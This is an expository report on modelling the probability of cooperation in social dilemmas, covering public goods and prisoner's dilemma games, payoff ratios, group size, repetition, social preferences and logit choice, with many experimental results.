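# Modelling the Probability of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, and Using Simulation to Design Institutions

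## What a social dilemma is and what a cooperation probability measures

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do. Saving fuel in a shortage, repairing a shared irrigation canal and keeping extra cattle off a common pasture can all take this form. Economists and political scientists also write of public goods problems, collective action problems or the tragedy of the commons. People in these situations cooperate far more often than they would if they were purely self-interested, but not always, and some cooperate more than others. Researchers therefore model the probability that a person will cooperate, given the payoffs, the other players and the person's own characteristics. Simulations then combine many of these modelled people to compute how a group would fare under different rules, such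 as fines for not cooperating.

The usual definition of a social dilemma comes from psychology. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives two conditions: each person receives a higher payoff for defecting (not cooperating) whatever the others do, and everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. During pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, for example, each resident gained by driving, because one car adds almost nothing to the smog, but all residents were worse off if everyone drove than if everyone walked or cycled.

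Dawes stated both conditions in terms of external payoffs, such as money or comfort. He distinguished these from utilities, which include everything that guides a person's choice, such as concern for others, social norms and conscience. For example, few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. Someone who cooperates in a social dilemma is therefore not necessarily confused about the payoffs, because a situation that is a dilemma in terms of payoffs may not be one in terms of that person's utilities.

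### The games

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both players receive R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, trace defection in this game to greed, because T exceeds R, and fear, because P exceeds S.

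In the linear public goods game more people can play, and they can cooperate by degrees. Each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put in a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by m, a number larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (m/n) × total contributions

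The fraction m/n is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each group member receives for every unit put in the common fund. If two players each have an endowment of 4, the MPCR is 0.75, and each player must give all or nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7, R = 6, P = 4 and S = 3.

*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used a game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, which gives an MPCR of 0.4. If each player either gives everything or keeps everything, one player's payoffs are as follows.

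| Others who contribute 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

If all four players contribute, each gets 32. If none does, each gets 20. If three contribute and one does not, the free rider gets 44 and the contributors get 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens than by giving them, because each token given returns only 0.4 to the giver. The group still gains from each contribution, because the same token brings the other three players 1.2 in total.

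Very different studies use an MPCR of 0.4. Villagers in Honduras and the language models in the main simulations of *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) both played at this value, in groups of five with the fund doubled.

Three related games appear later in the report. In a common-pool game, people draw on a shared stock. In Dawes's example, a pasture can feed ten bulls to 1,000 pounds each but eleven to only 900 pounds each, so a herdsman who adds a second bull gains 800 pounds while the total falls by 100. In a threshold game, the group obtains the public good only if contributions reach a set target. In a collective-risk game, if the group has not reached its target after several rounds, its members face a known risk of losing whatever they have kept.

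A target changes the incentives, because a player gains by contributing when that contribution would bring the group up to the target. Under Dawes's strict definition, a game with a target is no longer a social dilemma. Raub and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about which games count as social dilemmas, and many include these.

### What self-interest predicts and what people do

A player who cares only about tokens should contribute nothing in the four-player game, because keeping the tokens is better in every row of the table, whatever the other players do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Repeating the game does not make contributing worthwhile if everyone knows which round is the last and knows that the others reason in the same way. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the final round, so contributing in the round before cannot earn anything in return,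 and the same argument applies to each earlier round.

People often cooperate in experiments. *Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the experiments up to that time, reports that contributions were usually 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group. *Public good games and cooperation*, a CORE Econ textbook unit, reports that around 20% or more of players cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas that strangers play once, and around 50% do when the same two people play repeatedly.

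Contributions also tend to fall over the rounds. Ledyard reports an experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas in which the average fell from 51% of the endowment in the first round to 37% in the tenth. Nearly all of that drop came from groups with an MPCR of 0.3, where contributions fell from 43% to 17%. In groups with an MPCR of 0.75, they fell only from 60% to 57%. Fischbacher and Gächter found a decline in all six of their sessions, held with 140 students in Zurich. Each student had answered ten control questions correctly before play began, so it is hard to attribute the early contributions to misunderstanding of the rules.

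Contributions also decline among people who are not students. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 adults in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds for stakes that were large by local standards. Average contributions fell from just over 7 to roughly 6 of the 12 lempiras each player received per round. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 1.5 million decisions by some 135,000 players of an online game in which islanders donate wood to a shared sawmill. Cooperation in groups without newcomers started between 40% and 60% and then declined, much as in the laboratory, although the online players set their own pace over months and no experimenter fixed the MPCR.

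A model of cooperation has to produce both the substantial giving at the start and the usual decline. Pure self-interest doesn't explain the initial giving, and a fixed level of generosity doesn't explain the decline. The leading explanations for the decline involve how people respond to one another.

### Three quantities behind one phrase

"The probability of cooperation" can mean three different things, and a model may get one of them right and the others badly wrong.

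The cooperation rate in a group or an experiment is the share of choices that are cooperative or, where people can give part of their endowment, the average share they give. Researchers can calculate it directly from the data. The cooperation probability is the chance, according to a model, that a given person cooperates in a given situation. Researchers can't observe this probability directly, so they infer it from the person's repeated choices or from the choices of many people whom the model treats as alike. The chance that a group reaches a target depends on its members' combined choices and on how high the target is.

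Suppose a large population plays an all-or-nothing version of the four-player game for ten rounds in fixed, randomly formed groups. If everyone tosses a fair coin each round and contributes on heads, each person's cooperation probability is 0.5 and the cooperation rate is 50%. If instead half the people always contribute and half never do, the individual probabilities are 1 and 0, but the cooperation rate is still 50%.

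One round of play is not enough to distinguish a population in which everyone contributes on a coin flip from one in which half the people always contribute and the other half never do. In both, a random group of four has the same chance of containing any given number of contributors. The difference shows over ten rounds, because a coin-flipper has a 1 in 1,024 chance of contributing in all ten, while half the people in the split population do.

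Groups in the two populations differ just as sharply in how often they succeed, if success means making at least 30 of the group's 40 possible contributions. About 1 in 900 groups of coin-flippers would succeed, compared with 5 in 16 (31%) in the split population, where a group succeeds if it has three or four constant cooperators. The difference also matters for choosing rules. Expelling everyone who gave nothing in the first five rounds would remove every free rider from the split population, but it would remove only about 3% of the coin-flippers, who would be expelled because of bad luck.

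Real players fall somewhere between these extremes, and observing them repeatedly gives an idea of where. The correlation between players' contributions in one round and the next would be zero if everyone flipped a coin, and one if each player always made the same choice. In the Honduran villages it was between roughly 0.55 and 0.75, and the average contribution over all rounds was 53%. After the third round, contributions formed a low cluster and a high cluster, so the average described neither well. Still, fewer than one player in five gave either nothing or everything in the last round, so players did not divide cleanly into free riders and full contributors. Some of the persistence may also come from the groups, which stayed together throughout, rather than from the individual players.

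When a group must reach a contribution target, its cooperation rate and success rate can move in opposite directions. Ledyard reports an experiment by Suleiman and Rapoport in which five players held five tokens each and received a group bonus only if they contributed enough of the 25 tokens. When the experimenters raised the target from 10 tokens to 15 and then 20, average contributions rose from 53% to 66% and then 73%, but the share of groups that reached the target fell from 85% to 80% and then 39%. In a follow-up where players started with unequal numbers of tokens, raising the target had no significant effect on contributions, but the success rate fell again, to 12% at the highest target.

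In the original collective-risk experiment, even a small shortfall in contributions put all of a group's remaining money at risk. Six players started with €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. The group needed to contribute €120, half of its starting money. Only about half of the groups reached this target even when failure carried a 90% risk of losing the remaining money, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the experiment. A group that contributed 49% of its money would miss the target and one that contributed 51% would reach it, although their cooperation rates are almost the same.

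A group can also have a high chance of success when each member is unlikely to cooperate. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, as when several bystanders see an accident and any of them could call for help. Raub and colleagues give the solution for self-interested players who all use the same strategy. If helping costs K and the benefit is worth R to each of n people, each stands aside with probability (K/R) raised to the power 1/(n − 1). If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, each of two bystanders helps with probability 75%, and the chance that at least one helps is 94%. With five bystanders, each helps with probability 29%, and the chance that at least one helps is 82%. These figures are theoretical predictions, not measurements, but the 82% would hold for any five people who each decided independently and had a 29% chance of helping.

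### From a rule of behaviour to a change of rules

An institution here is a set of rules that fixes who may do what, what each person knows, and what follows from each action. Under the institution of the basic public goods game, players contribute privately, learn nothing about the others beforehand and share the fund equally. Adding a fine, a vote or a public list of contributors changes the institution, even if the people and their endowments stay the same. Ledyard uses this distinction between the rules and the people to argue for studying behaviour in these games. A better institution might bring a group closer to its best outcome, but choosing one requires predicting how individual choices will change with the rules.

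An agent-based simulation is one way to work that out. It is a computer model that calculates the group outcome from the interactions of many separate decision-makers, called agents, that follow stated rules. Arithmetic is enough for agents as simple as the coin-flippers and the split population. When each agent's choice depends on what the others did in the previous round, and chance also plays a part, it is usually easier to run the game many times on a computer and count the results.

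The modeller first specifies how many players the game has, what they own, the payoff from each choice, how often the players meet and what they see before choosing. The next step is to choose a rule for behaviour. It may be a habit, a response to other people's contributions, or a formula such as logit choice, which gives the more valuable option the higher probability without making it certain. The modeller estimates the rule's parameters from real players' data, simulates a group of agents who follow the estimated rule, and checks whether the simulation reproduces what real groups did. The modeller then changes the institution, holds everything else fixed, and runs the simulation again.

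Fischbacher and Gächter carried out much of this sequence in a single study. They asked participants how much they would give for each of the 21 possible average contributions by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. They also recorded what the same people gave over ten rounds and what they guessed the others would give, and ran simulations from the resulting estimates. They wanted to explain the decline in contributions rather than compare institutions, but a comparison would need the same steps.

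The cooperation rate alone is a poor measure of how well an institution works. Dawes warned that rewards and policing use up resources that the group could have kept. In the four-player game, a system of fines that got everyone to contribute but cost each player 15 tokens to run would leave each with 17, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had cooperated. Many studies therefore compare total payoffs, often as a share of the highest total the group could reach.

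The last step is to test the new rule on people, because they may react to a fine or a vote in ways that the earlier data gave no sign of. This should preferably be an out-of-sample test, which compares a model's predictions with data that were not used to fit it. Ledyard counted at least twelve design choices in a simple four-person experiment, including group size, discussion and whether contributions are public, and at least one experimenter had found that each of them affected contributions. Even with only two options per choice, there are 4,096 possible experiments. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 features of the game at once and sampled 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants, to find out where one institution, punishment, helps and where it does harm (*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*).

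## How payoffs, group size and repetition change the cooperation rate

People's cooperation in a social dilemma depends on the payoffs, the size of the group and the chance of meeting again. An experimenter or rule-maker can change all three without changing the people. Payoffs affect real players even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a purely selfish player would always defect, whether the temptation exceeds the reward by a cent or by a hundred dollars.

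### Describing a prisoner's dilemma with two numbers

A prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs, but its structure stays the same if every payoff rises by the same amount or if the currency changes. Two ratios are enough to describe that structure:

r1 = (R − P)/(T − S)

r2 = (R − S)/(T − S)

The ratio r1 is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, as a share of the range of payoffs. Anatol Rapoport proposed it in 1967, and psychologists call it the K index. The ratio r2 is the position of the reward for mutual cooperation within that range, and it is close to 1 when the reward is almost as large as the payoff from exploiting a cooperator. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, then r1 = 2/5 = 0.4 and r2 = 3/5 = 0.6.

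The two motives for defecting, greed and fear, can be calculated from these ratios. Greed, (T − R)/(T − S), equals 1 − r2, or 0.4 in the example. Fear, (P − S)/(T − S), equals r2 − r1, or 0.2. Subtracting both from 1 leaves r1, so a low r1 means that the obstacles to cooperation are large but does not show whether they consist of greed or fear. *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* (Ng, Au and Lai, 2024) gives two games that differ in this way.

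| | T | R | P | S | r1 | r2 | Cost of cooperating if the other cooperates | Cost of cooperating if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 35 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 5 | 20 |
| Game B | 35 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 20 | 5 |

Both ratios extend to larger groups if R is the payoff when everyone cooperates, P the payoff when everyone defects, T the payoff to a lone defector, and S the payoff to a lone cooperator. The four-player public goods game with an MPCR of 0.4 then has r1 = (32 − 20)/(44 − 8) = 0.33 and r2 = 0.67. Greed and fear are equal in any linear public goods game, because contributing lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do. Nay and Vorobeychik use both ratios as inputs to their fitted model of repeated play.

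### Payoffs in games that people play once

Changing one payoff usually changes several incentives. A higher R, for example, makes mutual cooperation more valuable and also reduces the temptation to defect, so an experiment that varies only R cannot show which of these effects matters. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) separates these incentives using eight games. The games cover every combination of the gain from mutual cooperation, (R − P)/R, at 0.20 or 0.60, the temptation, (T − R)/T, at 0.17 or 0.38, and the risk of cooperating, (P − S)/P, at 0.55 or 0.90.

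In the first study, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, were to play all eight games. Nobody learned any results until the end, and each game began with eight control questions about its payoffs. About a quarter of the online workers dropped out. In the second study, 1,609 online workers each played one of the games. The table shows the percentage who cooperated, with R = 500 throughout.

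| T | P | S | r1 | r2 | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
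| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

When people played all eight games, temptation had the largest effect. Raising it by 0.1 lowered cooperation by 4.1 percentage points among students and 5.1 among online workers. The same increase in the gain from mutual cooperation raised cooperation by 2.5 points among students and 1.5 among online workers. Risk had no clear effect in either group.

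The effect of temptation disappeared when each person played just one game. Only the gain from mutual cooperation still mattered. Each 0.1 increase in that gain changed the cooperation rate by 1.8 points, or about 7 points between its low and high values. People who play eight games in a row see the temptation rise and fall, which may draw their attention to it or suggest that the experimenter expects them to react. Such a design may therefore exaggerate how people would respond to a single set of payoffs in daily life.

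Across the 24 averages in the table, cooperation rises by about 3 points for each 0.1 increase in r1, and r1 accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. Some of the remaining variation comes from who was playing, because the students cooperated less in every game than the online workers who played the same set of games.

Payoffs also change what people expect of others. Participants in both studies guessed how likely the other player was to cooperate, and a larger gain from mutual cooperation tended to raise their guesses. Gächter and colleagues estimate that these expectations accounted for 23% and 37% of the gain's total effect on cooperation in the first study's two groups, and 15% in the second study. The estimates assume that nothing else influenced both the guess and the choice, which is hard to guarantee when people report both on the same screen.

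Risk may matter more for some expectations than for others. A player who expects cooperation in Game A gives up only 5 by cooperating, but one who expects defection gives up 20. In Game B these costs are reversed. Ng and colleagues measure the difference with an index called game riskiness:

game riskiness = (R − S)/[(R − S) + (T − P)]

The index compares how much the other player's choice matters to a cooperator, who gets R or S, with how much it matters to a defector, who gets T or P. It also equals r2/(1 + r1). Riskiness is 0.71 in Game A and 0.29 in Game B.

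In their first study, 146 students in Hong Kong, in groups of three to six, played 20 relevant games without feedback. All 20 games had an r1 of 0.4. Half had a riskiness of 0.7 and half 0.3. The students cooperated in 24.8% of the high-riskiness games and 12.9% of the low-riskiness games. A student's odds of cooperating rose with the share of others they expected to cooperate, by 5% per percentage point in the high-riskiness games and 2% in the low-riskiness games. Students who expected little cooperation from others cooperated more in the low-riskiness games than in the high-riskiness games.

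The overall difference fits the strong effect of temptation in the eight-game study. When r1 is 0.4, a riskiness of 0.7 implies an r2 of about 0.98, which leaves almost no greed and a great deal of fear, while a riskiness of 0.3 implies the reverse. The Hong Kong students also saw many games in a row, so the same caution applies. The link with expectations is better supported, because it persisted when Ng and colleagues later manipulated participants' expectations instead of asking about them. A model that adds a payoff term to an expectation term would miss this link, because the payoffs change how strongly expectations affect cooperation.

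### Capraro's prediction from payoffs alone

These regressions describe how cooperation changes with payoffs, but their coefficients have to be estimated from data. Capraro (2013), in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, computes a cooperation rate from the payoffs without fitting any parameter. He assumes that people forecast what they would earn in two cases, if everyone acted selfishly or if everyone acted as one coalition, and act on the more optimistic forecast.

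His worked example has T = $0.20, R = $0.15, P = $0.05 and S = 0. If both players act selfishly, both defect, so the selfish forecast is $0.05. If they act as a coalition, each gets $0.15 as long as neither abandons it. The incentive to abandon it is T − R = $0.05, the extra amount from exploiting a cooperator. The risk is R − P = $0.10, the loss if the other player abandons it too. Capraro sets the probability that a player abandons the coalition at

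incentive/(incentive + risk) = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3

Someone who stays in the coalition therefore expects $0.15 with probability 2/3 and S, which is zero, with probability 1/3. So the cooperative forecast is $0.10, which is higher than the selfish forecast.

The abandonment probability is not yet the predicted rate of defection. Capraro next assumes that both players consider only combinations of strategies that give each of them at least the better forecast, here $0.10. Within that limit each still prefers to cooperate as little as possible. If both cooperate with probability x, the lowest acceptable x solves

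0.15x² + 0.20x(1 − x) + 0.05(1 − x)² = 0.10

The solution is x = 0.5, so the model predicts 50% cooperation. In an online experiment with these payoffs, 58% of players cooperated under one description of the game and 65% under another. For a game with T = 10, R = 7, P = 3 and S = 0, the model predicts 25%, and 37% of players cooperated in the laboratory. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, it predicts about 18%.

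The eight games of Gächter and colleagues are a harder test because they came a decade after the model. The model predicts 67% and 66% cooperation in the first two games of the table, 21% and 15% in the next two, and none in the last four, where the selfish forecast of 400 is higher than the cooperative one. The first two predictions are close to the cooperation rates of online workers who played one game each. But in the last four games, between 28% and 56% of players cooperated. The model predicts the broad direction correctly but greatly overestimates the effect of the payoffs.

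Capraro says the model can predict only population averages, because age, culture, family history and other personal factors also affect cooperation. The Nottingham students all faced the same payoffs, yet 25% defected in all eight games, 8% cooperated in all eight, and 67% cooperated in some and defected in others.

### Why group size has no single effect

In a public goods game, whether cooperation is harder in larger groups depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is the multiplier divided by the group size, so the MPCR and the multiplier cannot both stay the same. If a group grows from 4 to 40 with a multiplier of 1.6, the MPCR falls from 0.4 to 0.04, and each contributor gets back only 4% of their own contribution. If the MPCR stays at 0.4, the multiplier has to rise to 16, and full cooperation returns 16 times what each member contributes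 instead of 1.6 times.

*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) compared the public goods game with an N-person prisoner's dilemma. The players were online workers who played once and had answered four comprehension questions correctly. In the public goods game, each player had 10 cents and the MPCR was 0.5. The average contribution was 3.9 cents in groups of 4 (62 people) and 6.9 cents in groups of 40 (66 people). The share who gave nothing fell from 48% to 21%.

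In their N-person prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 10 cents or give them up so that the other players shared 30 cents. Here cooperation fell with group size, from 41% in pairs (75 people) to 26% in groups of 11 (78 people). The evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence from the public goods game (p-values of 0.04 and 0.0002).

The payoff ratio r1 explains part of the contrast. In the public goods game, r1 rises from 0.5 with 4 players to 0.95 with 40, because full cooperation pays each member 20 cents in the small group and $2 in the large one. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, r1 stays at 0.5 because full cooperation pays 30 cents and full defection 10 cents at either size. Barcelo and Capraro conclude that group size on its own reduces cooperation, and that larger groups may cooperate more only when adding members also improves the payoffs.

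An extension of Capraro's model gives one possible reason for the decline. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, the incentive to abandon the coalition is 10 cents and the risk is 20 cents, so each player abandons it with probability 1/3. The other player in a pair therefore stays with probability 2/3, but all ten others in a group of 11 stay with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%, so the cooperative forecast falls sharply.

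The model correctly predicts the direction of the group-size effect in both games, but most of its predicted contributions and cooperation rates are inaccurate. In the public goods game, it predicts no contributions in groups of 4 and 3.5 cents in groups of 40, both far below what people gave. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, it predicts 50% cooperation in pairs, which is fairly close to the observed rate, but wrongly predicts none in groups of 11.

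Many real public goods stop improving once enough people contribute, and in such cases groups of intermediate size may cooperate most. Barcelo and Capraro cite a field study of China's Wolong Nature Reserve, where households put the most effort into monitoring the forest when they were in medium-sized groups. They pursued the idea in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (2015), noting that laboratory studies had found positive, negative and null effects of group size, while field studies suggested that cooperation peaks at an intermediate size.

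### How the chance of another round changes the choice

In a repeated game, a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. If the game continues with probability delta after each round, it lasts 1/(1 − delta) rounds on average. A player using grim trigger, a simple conditional strategy, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every round after that.

Two players who both follow it earn R in every round, or R/(1 − delta) in total. Someone who instead defects from the start against grim trigger earns T once and P in every later round, or T + delta × P/(1 − delta). Cooperating is at least as good when

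delta ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Above this equilibrium threshold, neither player can gain by defecting as long as the other follows grim trigger. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. The fraction is the same as Capraro's probability of abandoning a coalition, although it means something different here.

The equilibrium threshold does not depend on S, because it assumes that the other player will cooperate at first. Suppose instead that the other player is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect always. Grim trigger now earns R/(1 − delta) in the good case and S + delta × P/(1 − delta) in the bad one. Always defecting earns T + delta × P/(1 − delta) and P/(1 − delta). Adding the two cases for each strategy and simplifying shows that grim trigger does at least as well when

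R − P ≥ (1 − delta)(T − S), or delta ≥ 1 − r1

Economists call cooperation risk dominant above this value, meaning that it is the safer choice when the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the example, the threshold is 0.6. The expected total payoffs, averaged over the two kinds of opponent, are as follows.

| Delta | Average number of rounds | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
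| 0.50 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

If S fell from 0 to −5, the equilibrium threshold would still be 0.5, but r1 would fall to 0.2 and the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.8. A rule that protects cooperators from large losses can therefore make cooperation safer without making defection less profitable.

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play against a computer that followed grim trigger, which removed the uncertainty about the other player. The best policy was to cooperate if delta was above 0.5 and otherwise to defect. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% when delta was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7, a much steeper rise than in experiments between people. About a quarter of first choices at 0.7 were defections, even though cooperation paid more, so the probability of cooperation does not jump from 0 to 1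 at the threshold.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), shows that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but neither this condition nor risk dominance guarantees that they will. In several laboratory sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, it fell as players gained experience and ended far from complete.

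A similar calculation applies when players know which round is the last, although backward induction then predicts no cooperation. In the example, suppose a player expects the partner to play either grim trigger or constant defection. In a four-round game, the player does better with grim trigger than with constant defection if the chance that the partner plays grim trigger exceeds 20%. In a ten-round game, 6% is enough. This break-even chance is the size of the "basin of attraction" of always defecting. When it is small, cooperation is worth trying even with little trust.

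Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments with 340 participants and found that the value of cooperation helped to explain first-round cooperation even after accounting for the number of rounds. They then ran an experiment in which two treatments differed in length but had the same value of cooperation. First-round cooperation was similar in both, which suggests that longer games encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, rather than because people struggle to reason back from a distant last round.

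Experience has two opposing effects in these games. Players gradually learn to cooperate conditionally until some late round and then defect, which reduces early defections. Once they have learned this, they start defecting earlier as they play more games. In the five older experiments, average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in shorter ones. An estimate based on people's first game can therefore be too low for experienced players in long games and too high in short ones.

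### Comparing experiments across laboratories

In their meta-analysis *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) combined 2,340 cooperation rates from six decades of prisoner's dilemma and public goods experiments with 229,528 participants. They tested nine structural features, including conflict of interest, group size, communication, sanctions and whether players kept the same partner. Cooperation was higher when the conflict of interest was smaller, and communication and sanctions raised it most.

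*Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* uses r1 to measure the conflict of interest. It estimates that increasing r1 from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise a cooperation rate of 50% to about 59% when players could not communicate. When they could, the effect of r1 was about a fifth as large on the log-odds scale. The main model, which also included age, gender and field of study, explained about 13% of the variation between cooperation rates. Differences between people and details of the experiments that the model did not include could account for much of the rest.

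Group size had no clear effect in this comparison between studies. When Jin and colleagues combined experiments that varied group size within the same study, larger groups cooperated less, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations across 60 studies. They would expect the effect in a new study to fall between −1.36 and 0.66, so some experiments should find that larger groups cooperate more. Differences in what researchers hold fixed when they enlarge a group could explain this variation. Keeping the same partner raised cooperation within studies but had no clear effect in the comparison between studies. The within-study evidence on partners came from only ten studies and showed signs of publication bias.

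Comparisons between laboratories cannot fully separate the effect of one feature of a game from the effects of the researchers' other design choices. In the data of Jin and colleagues, psychology samples tended to come from older experiments, which more often used deception, more often let participants talk, and less often let them choose how much to contribute. Statistical adjustment can separate the effects of such differences only if the differences were recorded and enough experiments depart from the pattern. The team had to drop one important feature, whether players learned after each round what others had done, because coders could not agree on it often enough.

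The choice of games can also change the conclusion. A 2018 meta-analysis by Mengel covered 73 games and found that the risk of cooperating explained cooperation best, and that temptation added no further explanatory power. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the data using only the 36 games that were strict prisoner's dilemmas and in which mutual cooperation gave the highest joint payoff. The estimated effect of risk shrank by more than four fifths and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate was also less precise because it used only about half the games, so the reanalysis does not rule out an effect of risk.

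To separate the effects of a game's features, researchers have to vary many of them under the same procedures, as Alsobay and colleagues did in their punishment experiment.

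## Turning preferences and error into a probability of contributing

In the four-player public goods game with an MPCR of 0.4, a player who contributes all 20 tokens is 12 tokens worse off than if they had kept them, whatever the others do. To turn a loss like this into a probability of cooperating, most models first calculate what each action is worth to the player, including any concern for the other players' payoffs. They then add error, so the more valuable action is more likely but not certain.

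### Three ways of caring about others

The simplest concern for others is altruism. An altruistic player values each token that another player receives at a fixed fraction, alpha, of a token of their own:

utility = own payoff + alpha × sum of the others' payoffs

If players must give all 20 tokens or none, a contribution brings the other three players 8 tokens each, or 24 in total. The difference in value between contributing and keeping is therefore

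value difference = −12 + 24 × alpha

A player who never makes errors contributes if alpha is above 0.5. The other players' choices don't affect this decision, because they change neither the cost of contributing nor the benefit to others.

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) assume instead that people dislike unequal payoffs. A player compares their own payoff with that of each of the n − 1 others:

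utility = own payoff − envy × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead)/(n − 1) − guilt × (sum of the amounts by which others are behind)/(n − 1)

The guilt weight lies between 0 and 1, and the envy weight is at least as large, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. Someone with a guilt weight of 0.5 who is ahead of one other person is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to that person.

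In the all-or-nothing game, a player who keeps the tokens finishes 20 ahead of every contributor, and a contributor finishes 20 behind everyone who keeps them. If the player expects a share q of the others to contribute, then

value difference = −12 + 20 × [guilt × q − envy × (1 − q)]

When all three others contribute, the player also contributes if their guilt weight is above 0.6. But if one of the three keeps the tokens, no guilt weight that the theory allows is high enough, so one committed free rider can stop the whole group from contributing, even if the other three care strongly about equality.

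A higher MPCR lowers the cost of contributing and raises the benefit to others, so players need less altruism or guilt to contribute.

| MPCR | Cost of contributing 20 tokens | Benefit to the other three | Altruism needed | Guilt needed if all others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 36 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

However, inequity aversion does not guarantee higher contributions. At an MPCR of 0.6, a single free rider keeps everyone else from contributing. At 0.8, the other three can cooperate without the free rider if their envy is not too strong. Fehr and Schmidt used this effect of free riders to explain why people give so little at the end of repeated games. In the experiments they collected, 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round.

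Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, allow people to care about the total payoff and especially about whoever has less. For two players, they write

utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other player's payoff

where the weight w equals rho if the player is ahead and sigma if the player is behind. Inequity aversion is the case in which sigma is negative, so the player would like to pull down someone who is ahead. With what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences, both weights are positive and rho is the larger. They also let the weights fall if the other player has behaved badly.

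In a two-player public goods game with an all-or-nothing choice, a player whose partner contributes will also contribute if rho exceeds 1 − MPCR. If the partner free rides, the player contributes only if sigma exceeds that same threshold. Someone with social-welfare preferences may therefore contribute even when the other player does not, which an inequity-averse player would never do. Raising the MPCR from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the threshold for both rho and sigma from 0.4 to 0.2.

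The evidence from Charness and Rabin's 29 games, with 467 participants, favours social-welfare preferences over inequity aversion. When a small sacrifice would raise the total payoff but increase inequality, about half of the participants made it. But participants who were behind in payoff and had not been mistreated put a weight close to zero on the other player's payoff, so on average the concern for others came mostly from those who were ahead.

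### From value to probability: the logit rule

Without error, each of these models predicts that a given person either always contributes in a given situation or never does. The logit rule turns the value difference into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−lambda × value difference))

Lambda is the choice sensitivity. When it is zero, the player contributes with probability 0.5 whatever the values are. As lambda grows, the player chooses the better option more reliably. If lambda is 0.2 per token, a 5-token increase in the value of contributing multiplies the odds of contributing by exp(1), or about 2.7.

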